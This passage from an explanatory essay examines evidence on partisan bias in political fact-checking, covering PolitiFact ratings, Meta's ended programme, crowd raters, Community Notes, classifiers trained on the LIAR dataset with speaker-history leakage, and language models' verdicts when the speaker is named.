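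"Just as easily" goes too far, because fact-checkers publish their evidence, and any reader can check a claim about a vote or an unemployment rate. A shared bias would mainly affect claims where the evidence leaves room for judgement, and Lim found less agreement on those claims. Even so, Uscinski is right that agreement among people with similar politics is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different politics. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested agreement across political lines. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans tracked those of three professional fact-checkers about as closely as the professionals' ratings tracked one another, although the study used news articles rather than politicians' claims.

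Uscinski and Butler's original objections apply to both parties, so they do not explain why Republicans score lower. They do show how bias could enter, because the more facts a statement contains, the more freedom an editor has to decide which matters most. Fact-checkers do not entirely deny this. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described choosing a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and noted that editors' judgement might shift gradually over the years.

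### What would happen if the editors did not know who spoke?

None of these studies hid the speaker's name from professional fact-checkers, so none of them directly measured whether fact-checkers apply the same standards to both parties. Hiding the name throughout a fact-check would be difficult, because reporters contact the speaker and searching for the words of a claim usually reveals who said them.

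The final vote would be easier to test. A reporter could research the claim as usual, then prepare a second copy of the file without the speaker's name, party or other identifying details. One panel of three editors would rate the original and another panel the masked copy. If the gap between the parties disappeared in the masked ratings, different standards would be the cause. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the claims themselves or how reporters had chosen and researched them.

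Editors would sometimes guess the speaker's party from the wording, probably more often than Woon's participants did, so the test would tend to understate any bias.

### Why did Meta end its fact-checking programme?

On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. It had been paying organisations, including PolitiFact, to rate posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that their biases had shown in what some of them chose to check and how they checked it. Meta turned instead to Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections.

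Fact-checkers replied that they had added information to posts and had never removed any, since Meta alone decided what to do with a post they had rated. Angie Holan, a former editor of PolitiFact who by then led the International Fact-Checking Network, also pointed out that Meta's partners had to follow a code requiring them to be non-partisan and open about their methods. The point about removing posts answers Zuckerberg's other complaint, which was about censorship. The code sets out what fact-checkers promise to do, but the studies above give only incomplete evidence on whether they do it. Meta published no comparison of the parties' claims that would settle the matter either.

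The programme probably changed the mix of published fact-checks. In Chuai and colleagues' data, "Facebook fact-checks" is the most common topic label, with 4,335 statements, 92 percent of which were rated false. This high share is expected, because partners were looking for misleading posts. Meta exempted politicians' own posts from the programme, so its end is weak evidence about how fact-checkers treat politicians' claims. However, because it ended, tallies from before and after 2025 may cover different mixtures of claims.

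The loss of Meta's funding has added to a wider shortage of money for fact-checking. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found that the vast majority of fact-checking projects worldwide were still working. But it also cites a survey of more than 100 fact-checkers in which three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Organisations with fewer reporters check fewer claims, so their choice of claims has even more influence on each party's record.

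## Do crowds of ordinary raters judge by party?

There are too few professional fact-checkers for the number of claims in circulation, so researchers and social media companies have turned to crowds of ordinary people, who are cheaper and faster. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) paid workers $1.50 to judge eleven statements, or about $1.40 for ten people's verdicts on one statement. Researchers also use crowd ratings to train classifiers, which can then pick up biases in the ratings, as Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*.

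### How do ten ratings become one verdict?

A crowd's verdict can depend on how the organiser combines its ratings. Suppose six people rate a claim False and four rate it Pants on Fire, while a second claim gets six ratings of False and four of True. A majority vote makes both claims False, and so does the median, which is the middle rating when all ten are in order. But on a scale from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True, the averages are 0.6 and 2.6, which separates the claim that everyone rejected from the one that split the crowd. Roitero and colleagues found that the average also matched professional verdicts best, whereas majority votes tended to make false claims look too true.

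Averaging cancels partisan bias only if the two sides are equally strong. Among Roitero's workers, 47 percent leaned Democratic and 22.5 percent preferred the Republicans. If each of these partisans rated their own side's claims half a step too high and the other side's half a step too low, the average would be about an eighth of a step too high for Democrats' claims and an eighth too low for Republicans'. Both groups would be equally biased, but the resulting gap of about a quarter of a step would be only a little smaller than the gap between the parties in RJI's tally of PolitiFact ratings.

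### Do paid raters favour their own side?

*Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2020) found that they do, at least in that raters tended to trust content that matched their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it false. The study used 1,200 ratings of 120 statements by public figures, according to *The Magnitude of Truth* (Soprano, Tapu and colleagues, 2025). The finding does not show whether a conservative who accepts a false claim about immigration trusts the politician who made it or simply likes the claim.

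La Barbera and colleagues also found that raters who had a fine-grained scale mostly used a few extreme values. A rater who answers only 0 or 5 shifts the average more than one who answers 2 or 3, so this habit could give biased raters extra weight.

Roitero and colleagues recruited about 600 Americans through Mechanical Turk. They used 120 claims rated by PolitiFact and 60 rated by Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check, with equal numbers from each country's two main parties. Ten people rated each claim on a three-level scale, ten others on a six-level scale, and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100, for a total of 5,400 ratings. Everyone had to find a web page to support each verdict, using a search engine that excluded the two fact-checkers' sites.

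Raters saw the claim, the speaker's name and the year. The speaker's party is not listed among the things they saw, so they had to know it or work it out. The setting is not listed either, so the experiment cannot measure how knowing the setting affects raters' judgements. The researchers did balance the PolitiFact claims across the five most common settings in the LIAR dataset, which stopped any one setting from dominating the sample.

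Individual raters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring between 0.07 and 0.13 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But once the researchers merged PolitiFact's six ratings into a true half and a false half, the crowd's average ratings for the two halves differed reliably on every scale. The crowd did worse on claims PolitiFact rated near the middle.

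Roitero and colleagues measured discernment using only claims from the true and false ends of the scale, and found that it differed somewhat with raters' politics. Liberals scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than conservatives. The researchers also treated views on a Mexican border wall as an indirect sign of political leaning, and opponents of the wall scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than supporters on PolitiFact's claims. But discernment did not differ reliably by the party raters said they belonged to or by their views on climate regulation. The spread within the liberal and conservative groups was about three times the gap between them, so a rater's politics poorly predicts that person's discernment.

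A gap in discernment is not evidence of partisan bias. Detecting bias requires comparing how each group rated claims from its own party and from the other, a comparison Roitero and colleagues do not report. Discernment here means agreement with professional fact-checkers, so if PolitiFact's editors lean liberal, as their critics say, liberal raters would score higher partly because they share the editors' outlook.

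### Do raters trust the claim or the speaker?

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had 200 American workers rate the same 180 claims in more detail. Workers first gave an overall verdict, then scored seven qualities, including whether the claim was correct and whether the speaker was generally trustworthy.

The scores for correctness and for the speaker's trustworthiness were among the most closely related. In about 80 percent of pairs of PolitiFact claims, ignoring ties, the claim whose speaker seemed more trustworthy also had the higher average overall verdict (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.60). For the Australian claims the figure was 78 percent. However, when Soprano and colleagues estimated the overall verdict from all seven qualities together, correctness accounted for about 23 percent of the variation and trustworthiness for only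 about 2 percent.

It would be easy to conclude that raters believed claims because they trusted the speakers, but the influence may have run the other way. Workers spent 85 seconds on the overall verdict, on average, and less than ten on the speaker's trustworthiness. Many may have decided that a speaker was trustworthy because they had just found the claim to be true. The Australian claims point in this direction. Few Americans have an opinion of Australian politicians, yet trust in the speaker and belief in the claim were almost as closely linked for them as for American politicians. (Some workers may have learned about the speakers while searching for evidence.)

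Draws and colleagues gave the same claims to another 302 American workers in nearly the same task, and asked them directly how much they liked each speaker. They measured how far each worker's verdict differed from the professional one on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Workers rated claims 0.33 too high on average, and they tended to overrate claims more when they liked the speaker more. The correlation was 0.25, so liking accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in their errors.

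The same data gave no reliable evidence that raters favoured claims from their own party, or that Republicans and Democrats made different errors overall. Draws and colleagues treat this as inconclusive, and they could have missed a small bias. Still, a link with liking the speaker and none with party resembles Swire and colleagues' finding that, when statements carried Donald Trump's name, people's opinion of him mattered more than their party. Raters also had to look for evidence, which may have weakened the effect of party, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. The study did not assign raters to like or dislike a speaker, so a rater may have come to like a politician because the claim seemed true.

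Several other traits predicted errors, though not always the expected ones:

| Trait of the rater | Relation to the size of errors |
|---|---|
| Confidence in their own verdicts | More confident raters made larger errors |
| Belief in science | Stronger believers made larger errors, but only after allowing for the other traits |
| Trust in politics | No reliable relation |
| Score on a reasoning test | No reliable relation |

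Draws and colleagues predicted that belief in science would make people more accurate. Belief in science had no noticeable relation to errors on its own, so the result may not hold up in another sample. Roitero and colleagues found that people who did better on the reasoning test were slightly better at telling true statements from false ones, but the newer data did not confirm this.

Findings about party were just as inconsistent. Before running their own experiment, Draws and colleagues found in Soprano's data that Republicans overrated claims more than other raters did, and that people slightly tended to overrate their own side. Neither pattern reappeared reliably in the new data. The clearest difference there was between two Australian parties. American raters overrated Labor's claims by 0.51 and those of its main rival, the Liberals, by 0.08. Party loyalty is very unlikely to explain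 this, since the raters were American. More likely, the 30 Labor claims happened to include more that sounded true, and the same kind of accident could make a crowd look biased for or against an American party.

Party bias could even make raters more accurate. In Soprano's data, raters were generally too ready to believe claims, and suspicion of other parties partly corrected this. As a result, the average rater judged other parties' claims more accurately than those of their own party. The same suspicion would make a crowd less accurate if it were already too sceptical.

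### Whom do volunteers choose to check?

Volunteer raters, unlike paid ones, choose which claims to judge. The largest volunteer system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which started in 2021 as Birdwatch and which Meta later imitated. Contributors rate the notes that others have written on posts, and a program publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) counts more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from roughly 1.3 million raters up to December 2025.

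Allen, Martel and Rand studied the early volunteers in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors were more likely to judge a post negatively if its author was a political opponent, and to call a note unhelpful if an opponent had written it. The review also reports that partisanship often predicts contributors' judgements better than the content does.

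Still, many of the flags were accurate. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the posts that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed in 86 percent of cases. That is a generous test, since only one professional had to agree. Even so, volunteers who look for opponents' errors can find real ones. But the overall tally is skewed, because similar errors by their own side go unflagged.

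Martel (2024) found the same combination of bias and accuracy in a survey and in data from Community Notes. More politically motivated people took part more, and their flags favoured their own side more strongly. Yet they were at least as good as less motivated people at telling misleading posts from accurate ones. A platform that excluded its most partisan volunteers might therefore lose some of its best checkers.

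None of this isolates the effect of the author's name. Republicans and Democrats post different things, so a volunteer who flags opponents may be reacting to what they wrote. Showing volunteers the same posts under different names would reveal how much depends on the name and how much on the content.

### Why do Republicans' posts get more notes?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each author's party mainly from the accounts that person followed.

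| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes proposed | 60% | 40% |
| Notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. About half of that imbalance arose when volunteers chose which posts to write notes on, and the rest when raters judged the notes. When the researchers used only one method of inferring party, the ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. The ratio was largest for health, where Republicans had written 82 percent of the posts with helpful notes.

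Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content. Between the two parties, Republicans' posts drew 60 percent of the notes that volunteers proposed and 70 percent of those rated helpful. They argue that this isn't because Republicans post more, since Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts. Having more Democrats among the volunteers could explain the imbalance in proposed notes, but the imbalance should then have shrunk among helpful notes, which require agreement across political lines.

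*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) reports that citing a politically biased source lowered a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.8 percent if the source leaned left and by 1.5 percent if it leaned right. If left-leaning raters controlled the outcome, one would expect them to penalise notes that cite right-leaning sources more heavily.

But raters can only judge notes that somebody has written. If volunteers examine Republicans' posts more closely, the tally will have the same selection bias that may affect PolitiFact's, even if every note deserves its helpful rating. Renault and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that political bias among raters cannot explain the asymmetry. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) say in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that it is an open question whether such differences come from biased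 selection or from the misinformation in circulation.

Which party looks worse depends partly on which group of X users chooses the posts. Since July 2024, users who are not contributors have been able to request a note on a post, and Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs say that these requests disproportionately target Democrats. Contributors respond differently. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Request a Note* that, among 98,685 posts with at least five requests, those by Republicans were more likely to receive a note.

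Published notes are also an incomplete record of what volunteers got right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which the program's choice of notes was highly sensitive to raters' political biases. Published notes can later disappear because the program keeps counting new ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that 30 percent of 43,782 published notes later lost their helpful status. After a note was published, people who usually disagreed with its writer rated it more negatively, and notes on left-leaning authors' posts were more likely to disappear.

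A count of surviving notes would therefore miss a larger share of the notes on Democrats' posts, but this probably has little effect on the ratio. Even if a third of the notes on Democrats' posts had vanished and only a quarter of those on Republicans' posts had, restoring them all would lower the ratio from 2.3 to just over 2. Selection could account for the whole difference only if a misleading post by a Republican were more than twice as likely to end up with a helpful note as an equally misleading post by a Democrat. It seems more likely that there is some real difference between the parties' posts on X, though its size is unknown.

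*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* reports that Renault's data included posts by 18,251 Republicans and 20,889 Democrats. That is about seven proposed notes per Republican account and four per Democratic one, but the difference may come from a few prolific accounts that raise the Republican average considerably. Most of these users are also not politicians, so a high rate of misleading posts among a party's supporters on X would be weak evidence about a claim by one of its senators.

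## What do trained classifiers learn from the speaker and the setting?

In the late 2010s, researchers automating fact-checking often trained classifiers on verdicts that professional fact-checkers had published. Training adjusts a classifier to match those verdicts as often as possible. The classifier can therefore use any pattern that improves the match, whether it comes from the evidence, the speaker or the editors' choice of claims.

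LIAR made this kind of training practical for political claims. According to Wang, two earlier collections contained 221 and 300 statements, too few to train on. LIAR has 12,836 statements from about 3,300 speakers, mostly dating from 2007 to 2016. Republicans made 5,687 of them and Democrats 4,150, while 2,185 have no party affiliation, such as anonymous Facebook posts. Five of the six ratings have between 2,063 and 2,638 statements each, and Pants on Fire has 1,050. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) still used LIAR as a benchmark.

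The setting field is a short free-text description, such as "on 'Meet the Press'", "presidential announcement speech" or "radio interview". It mixes occasion and medium. It also sometimes repeats the speaker field, as in one record where the speaker is "Facebook posts" and the setting is "social media posting".

### How does a network combine a claim with its speaker?

Wang built a hybrid neural network that processes the words and the cues separately and then joins the results:

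1. The network replaces each word of the claim with a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways have similar lists.
2. Filters slide along the sentence a few words at a time. Each filter responds strongly to a pattern it has learned, and the network keeps only its strongest response.
3. The speaker's name, party, job and other fields also become lists of numbers, which start out random and change during training. A second set of filters looks for combinations of fields, and a further layer summarises the result.
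4. The network joins the summary of the words to the summary of the cues and converts the combination into six probabilities, one for each rating. The highest is its verdict.

None of these steps involves checking evidence. From a record such as Nancy Pelosi's, the network can learn only that claims containing "everybody", or claims by party leaders, tend to get low ratings.

Wang tested the network on 1,283 claims it had not trained on, and also reported scores on a separate validation set, which researchers use to adjust a model before the final test. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each version chose exactly the right rating out of six:

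| What the classifier used | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common rating) | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Text alone | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| Text and speaker's name | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Text and job | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Text and home state | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Text and party | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Text and venue | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Text and credit history | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| Text and everything | 24.7 | 27.4 |

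On the test claims, each of these cues lowered the score when Wang added it alone. Adding everything at once raised the score by 0.4 points, or about five more correct verdicts out of 1,283. On the validation claims, however, the speaker's name and job helped, and adding everything lowered the score.

Differences this small are mostly noise. With 1,283 claims, chance alone typically moves a score near 25 percent by a little over one point in either direction. The table does not support Wang's conclusion that combining the cues with text brought significant improvements. The comparison was also uneven, because the text-only network had 128 filters of each size and the hybrid had ten. If the hybrid used the text less well as a result, that could have hidden some benefit from the cues.

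The score of 24.3 percent for text and venue is the most direct result on setting in this line of research. The network was no more accurate when given a free-text description of where the speaker was. The venue could still be informative, since a network learns little from a description that occurs only a few times, and one that starts from random numbers may not learn that "on 'Meet the Press'" and "television interview" describe similar settings.

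### Why did later systems gain so much from speaker profiles?

Within months, Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, reported a score of 41.5 percent on the same test claims. They used an LSTM, a network that processes words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. A second LSTM processed the speaker's profile.

They also added attention, which gives some words more weight than others, and let the speaker's profile help set the weights. A word such as "everybody" could therefore get more weight when one politician said it than when another did.

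Long and colleagues tested the parts of the profile separately and together. With attention, the scores were:

| Speaker information | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Party | 25.7% |
| Job | 25.7% |
| Location | 26.8% |
| Credit history | 38.5% |
| Party, job and location | 27.9% |
| All four | 41.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from credit history, the count of past verdicts on the speaker's statements. Party alone added 0.2 points. Long and colleagues had suggested that speakers exaggerate at campaign rallies and find it harder to lie to a congressional inquiry. Their result for location supports this only weakly, because the gain was about one point and the LIAR field they call "location of speech" holds the speaker's home state.

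Other systems showed the same pattern. *Detecting Fake News with Capsule Neural Networks* (2020) reports 39.5 percent accuracy with credit history, compared with 24 to 25 percent with party, state or job. In *Exploiting a speaker's credibility to detect fake news*, Kirilin and Strube (2018) replaced LIAR's credit histories with a larger set of counts. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) reports that their accuracy rose from 41.5 to 45.7 percent, and that the network gave more attention to the speaker's credit than to the claim. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines a prediction, but here they agree with the accuracy scores.

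### How does a credit history give away the answer?

Wang gives the credit history of Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, as (19, 32, 34, 58, 33). The numbers count his claims rated Pants on Fire, False, Barely True, Half True and Mostly True, in that order. When the classifier rates a Romney claim, these counts already include the verdict on that claim.

This matters little for Romney, because one verdict is a small part of a total of 176. But LIAR has fewer than four claims per speaker on average, and famous politicians made a large share of them, so many speakers must have only one or two. Suppose PolitiFact has rated a county commissioner once. If the credit history is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the claim was False. If it is all zeros, the claim was True, because LIAR has no count for True. In either case, a classifier can get the verdict right without using the claim's text.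 Computer scientists call this a leak, because the input contains information about the correct answer.

Wang warned researchers to subtract the current statement's verdict from the credit history counts before using them. Long and colleagues don't mention this step in describing their method. Their network scored 36.8 percent with credit history and no attention, while Wang's scored 24.1 percent with credit history. If Long and colleagues left the current verdict in the counts, that could explain much of the difference, but the two networks were also built differently, so the scores alone don't show whether it does.

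Subtracting each claim's own rating from the speaker's totals may not stop the rating from leaking either. If Romney's totals are the same in all of his records, then after subtraction his False claims each have a False count of 31, and his other claims each have 32. A flexible classifier trained on enough Romney claims could learn to infer the rating from that difference. The totals also include verdicts from after the claim, so a remark from 2008 might be paired with totals that include Romney's verdicts from 2012.

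A sounder credit history would count only the verdicts published before each claim. Researchers cannot build one from LIAR alone, because the fields listed on its page on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, do not include a date.

Another fault in LIAR is that its credit histories omit the count of True ratings. Two politicians who have each received ten ratings of False and ten of Half True look identical, even if one has also received a hundred ratings of True and the other none, so nobody can work out a base rate from these records. Oshikawa and colleagues give the example of Rick Perry, then the governor of Texas, who said in a radio interview that a wall on the Mexican border would take years to build. PolitiFact rated the claim True, but his credit history contains 143 verdicts, none of them True. Kirilin and Strube's replacement data, *Speaker2Credit* (2018), includes the count for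 True, which may partly explain why it worked better.

Even a complete and correctly dated speaker history would reflect the selection bias in PolitiFact's choice of claims. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) leaves out all of LIAR's speaker information partly for this reason, since a classifier could misjudge a politician's everyday statements even if it had trained on claims by the same person. The classifier would also have no history to use for a new account.

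A speaker's credit history can still predict PolitiFact's next rating well, because the same editors will probably choose the next claim in the same way. A benchmark score measures only how well a classifier predicts those ratings.

### How well does party do by itself?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, assembled a simpler version of LIAR in order to test language models. It contains only claims by Republicans and Democrats, sorted into true and false:

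| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 808 | 1,299 | 2,107 |
| Democrats | 807 | 633 | 1,440 |
| Both | 1,615 | 1,932 | 3,547 |

A program that always answers "false" gets 1,932 claims right, or 54.5 percent. One that answers "false" for every Republican and "true" for every Democrat gets 1,299 Republican and 807 Democratic claims right, a total of 2,106, or 59.4 percent. Using the party label raises accuracy by almost five percentage points, even though the program ignores the claims themselves.

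The program scores well because 62 percent of the Republican claims in this set are false, compared with 44 percent of the Democratic ones. It would score just as well if that difference came entirely from which claims the editors chose or what standards they applied. It would rate Pelosi's sentence about health care true and Perry's remark about the wall false, the opposite of PolitiFact's ratings. It would also change its verdict every time a claim was reattributed to a speaker from the other party.

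The program accepts every Democratic claim and rejects every Republican one, so its discernment within either party is zero. Across both parties, however, it accepts 50 percent of true claims and 33 percent of false ones. That overall discernment of 17 points can make it look as if the program can tell true claims from false ones. Researchers can expose the shortcut by scoring each party separately. The program gets 61.7 percent of Republican claims and 56.0 percent of Democratic claims right, exactly what it would get by always giving the more common answer for each party.

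Classifiers that used the full text of a claim did not do much better than party alone, which gives an advantage of nearly five points over a constant answer. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* reports that the best earlier text-only results were 62 percent on a two-way version of LIAR that counts Half True and above as true. Always answering "true" would have scored about 56 percent on its test set, so the text gave those classifiers an advantage of under six points. The party figure comes from a version of LIAR with different claims, so the scores are not directly comparable.

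A classifier may still rely on party after the party field is removed, because the wording of a claim can reveal the speaker's party. Woon's participants often guessed the party from the claim alone, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples could learn the same associations. Some of text-only classifiers' advantage could therefore come from party too. Comparing their scores within each party would help show how much.

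### What happens when a classifier learns names?

Names inside a text can serve as shortcuts in the same way as a speaker field. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, call this *entity bias*, where an entity is a named person, place or organisation. They studied posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that the link between a name and the truth could reverse within a year:

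| Name in the post | Fake, 2010–2017 | Fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 posts | 67% of 144 posts |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 | 89% of 95 |
| Huawei | 0% of 21 | 23% of 43 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |

A detector trained on the earlier posts would learn to treat Trump's name as a sign of real news, and would then misclassify most of the 2018 posts that mentioned him. Some of the early percentages are based on very few posts, so they are unreliable for predicting later ones. The percentages are also for people mentioned in posts, who may not be the source of the claim.

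The problem is worst when the labels depend on the source. Oshikawa and colleagues describe a dataset of 15,500 Facebook posts, all labelled as hoaxes if they came from conspiracy pages and as non-hoaxes if they came from science pages. A classifier trained on it may learn only to recognise the 32 pages.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to train two models together. One has only the names in a post, and the other, the detector, has the whole text. Each produces a score that is positive for fake and negative for real, and training combines the two:

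probability that the post is fake = σ(0.8 × text score + 0.2 × name score)

The function σ turns any score into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. Suppose a real post mentions Trump, the detector gives the post a score of 0, and the name model has already learned to give Trump a score of −3. The combined score is −0.6, which means a 35 percent probability that the post is fake, compared with 50 percent without the name model. The correct probability is 0, so the error left for the detector to correct is 35 percentage points instead of 50. Training pushes the detector less strongly to associate Trump's name with real news, because the name model already accounts for part of that association.

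After training, Zhu and colleagues discard the name model and use only the detector's score. The detector still receives the names, because a claim such as "Trump signed the bill" makes no sense without them. The example also suggests that the name model reduces the pressure to learn from names but does not remove it, so the detector can still pick up some entity bias.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on five detectors, training on older posts and testing on posts from 2018. On Weibo, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The weakest detector went from 77.9 to 80.6 percent, and the strongest from 84.4 to 85.8. Calling every Weibo test post real would be right 79.7 percent of the time. On GossipCop, a collection of English-language celebrity news, the changes ranged from zero to 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the length of the articles, which gives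 a detector more information besides names.

The strongest version went into use in a Chinese detection system that handled thousands of suspicious posts a day. The gains are modest, and part of them may come from the training also randomly deleting or masking some words and names. Higher accuracy on later posts is also only indirect evidence that the model relies less on names. A more direct test would replace one name with another in the same post and measure how much the score changed.

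The same technique could work on a speaker field. Researchers would train one model on the speaker alone, combine it with a model of the claim, and discard the speaker model after training. This would suit a checker who wants verdicts to depend on evidence, but it would lose whatever the speaker's record legitimately adds when evidence is scarce.

*Truth over Tricks* (2025) examines four shortcuts other than names: sentiment, writing style, topic, and how predictable the wording is. It uses instructions to rewrite a passage in a different tone or style while keeping the content the same, much as an attribution swap changes only the named speaker.

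### What has replaced these classifiers?

Text-only classifiers seem to have reached a limit on LIAR. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) compared methods ranging from simple word counts to combinations of many models. Their weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed claims and false alarms, levelled off at about 0.32 on the six-way task and 0.64 on the two-way task. Simple word counts often did better than elaborate representations of meaning. The study concludes that further progress will probably require outside knowledge. This is to be expected, since a typical claim is only about 18 words long and rarely contains the evidence for or against it.

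Newer systems therefore look for evidence. FEVER, an early dataset for this purpose, contains 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia and marks the sentences that support or refute each one. Oshikawa and colleagues report that one of its creators, Andreas Vlachos, worried that relying too heavily on the identity of a speaker or publisher could silence minorities. Language models that can search for sources have since taken over much of automated fact-checking.

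The evidence paired with a claim can also leak its rating. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), which describes a fact-checking system of several cooperating language-model agents, discusses a dataset of PolitiFact claims paired with evidence. Some of that evidence came from PolitiFact's own analysis, written after the editors had begun checking the claim, and it could hint at the rating or even state it. A system that finds such a passage can give the right verdict by copying the fact-checker's answer, as a classifier can with the county commissioner's credit history.

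## Do language models change their verdict when told who spoke?

A classifier trained on LIAR learns the gap between the parties from thousands of PolitiFact ratings. A language model can rate a claim without first studying those ratings, but its training text probably included a great deal about politicians, their parties and past fact-checks of their claims. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether information about the speaker affects a model's verdicts, using their set of 3,547 claims by Republicans and Democrats. A program that uses only the party label is right on 59.4 percent of these claims.

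The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2. Each model received every claim in four versions: alone, with the speaker's name, with the speaker's party, and with both. It had to answer 1 for true or 0 for false. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

| Model | Information given | Accuracy | False positives | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
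|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claim alone | 67.7% | 5.9% | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | With speaker | 70.6% | 14.9% | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | With party | 69.6% | 11.2% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | With both | 70.0% | 13.1% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Claim alone | 64.5% | 14.6% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | With speaker | 62.3% | 17.0% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | With party | 59.7% | 23.0% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | With both | 60.8% | 20.4% | 59% | 37% |

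Jeoung and colleagues report accuracy and false positives but do not define a false positive. Since 1 meant true, a false positive is presumably a false claim that the model called true. The false positive rate seems to be a share of all answers, not of false claims. For example, Llama 2 answered about 135 prompts in one condition and had a rate of 0.007, or one in 135.

The last two columns follow from that reading and are approximate. With the claim alone, GPT-4 was right 67.7 percent of the time and 5.9 percent of its answers were false positives, so the other 26.4 percent must have been true claims that it rejected. True claims make up 45.5 percent of the set, so it accepted the remaining 19.1 percentage points, or about 42 percent of the true claims.

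Naming the speaker made GPT-4 more inclined to answer "true" and improved its discernment from 31 points to 41. GPT-3.5 did worse when told the speaker's party, because it accepted many more false claims and only a few more true ones. Its accuracy was 59.7 percent, barely higher than that of the program that ignores the claim. Gemini's accuracy changed by one point at most.

When given the speaker's party, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 accepted more claims from both parties, by similar amounts, so neither model became much more partisan. With the claim alone, GPT-4 accepted 32 percent of Democrats' claims and 20 percent of Republicans'. With the party label, it accepted 46 and 32 percent. GPT-3.5's acceptance rate rose from 44 to 55 percent for Democrats and from 36 to 48 percent for Republicans.

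The wording of the prompt may explain some of this leniency. The task was to detect the "authenticity" of a statement, which could mean whether the named politician really said it. Because the politician had said it in every case, this reading would lead a model to answer "true" more often when given the name.

Jeoung and colleagues draw attention to Llama 2, whose accuracy on Democrats' claims rose from 48.2 to 73.9 percent when the prompt named the speaker's party, while its accuracy on Republicans' claims fell from 60.2 to 57.1 percent. But the party label's clearest effect was to cut the share of prompts that got a usable answer, from 72.6 percent with the claim alone to 3.8 percent with the label. The 73.9 percent is only 17 correct answers out of 23, so the margin of error runs from about 53 to 87 percent, and the 23 claims that Llama 2 answered may not be typical of the rest.

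### Do models exaggerate the differences between the parties?

The test on LIAR was a side experiment for Jeoung and colleagues, whose main finding is that models exaggerate how far apart the parties are. They compared models' answers with responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves and the parties on numbered scales.

One question runs from 1, for government health insurance, to 7, for private insurance. Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. People who were asked to place the parties put them at 5.1 and 2.9, a slight exaggeration. GPT-3.5 put them at 6.9 and 2.3. Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a number, γ:

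model's placement of a party = its supporters' average + γ × (its supporters' average − the other party's average)

For GPT-3.5 and the Republicans, γ is 1.11, since 6.9 = 4.9 + 1.11 × (4.9 − 3.1). A γ of 0 would mean no exaggeration. Averaged over ten questions, γ was 0.44 for people and ranged from 0.59 to 1.66 across six models, though it varied widely from question to question.

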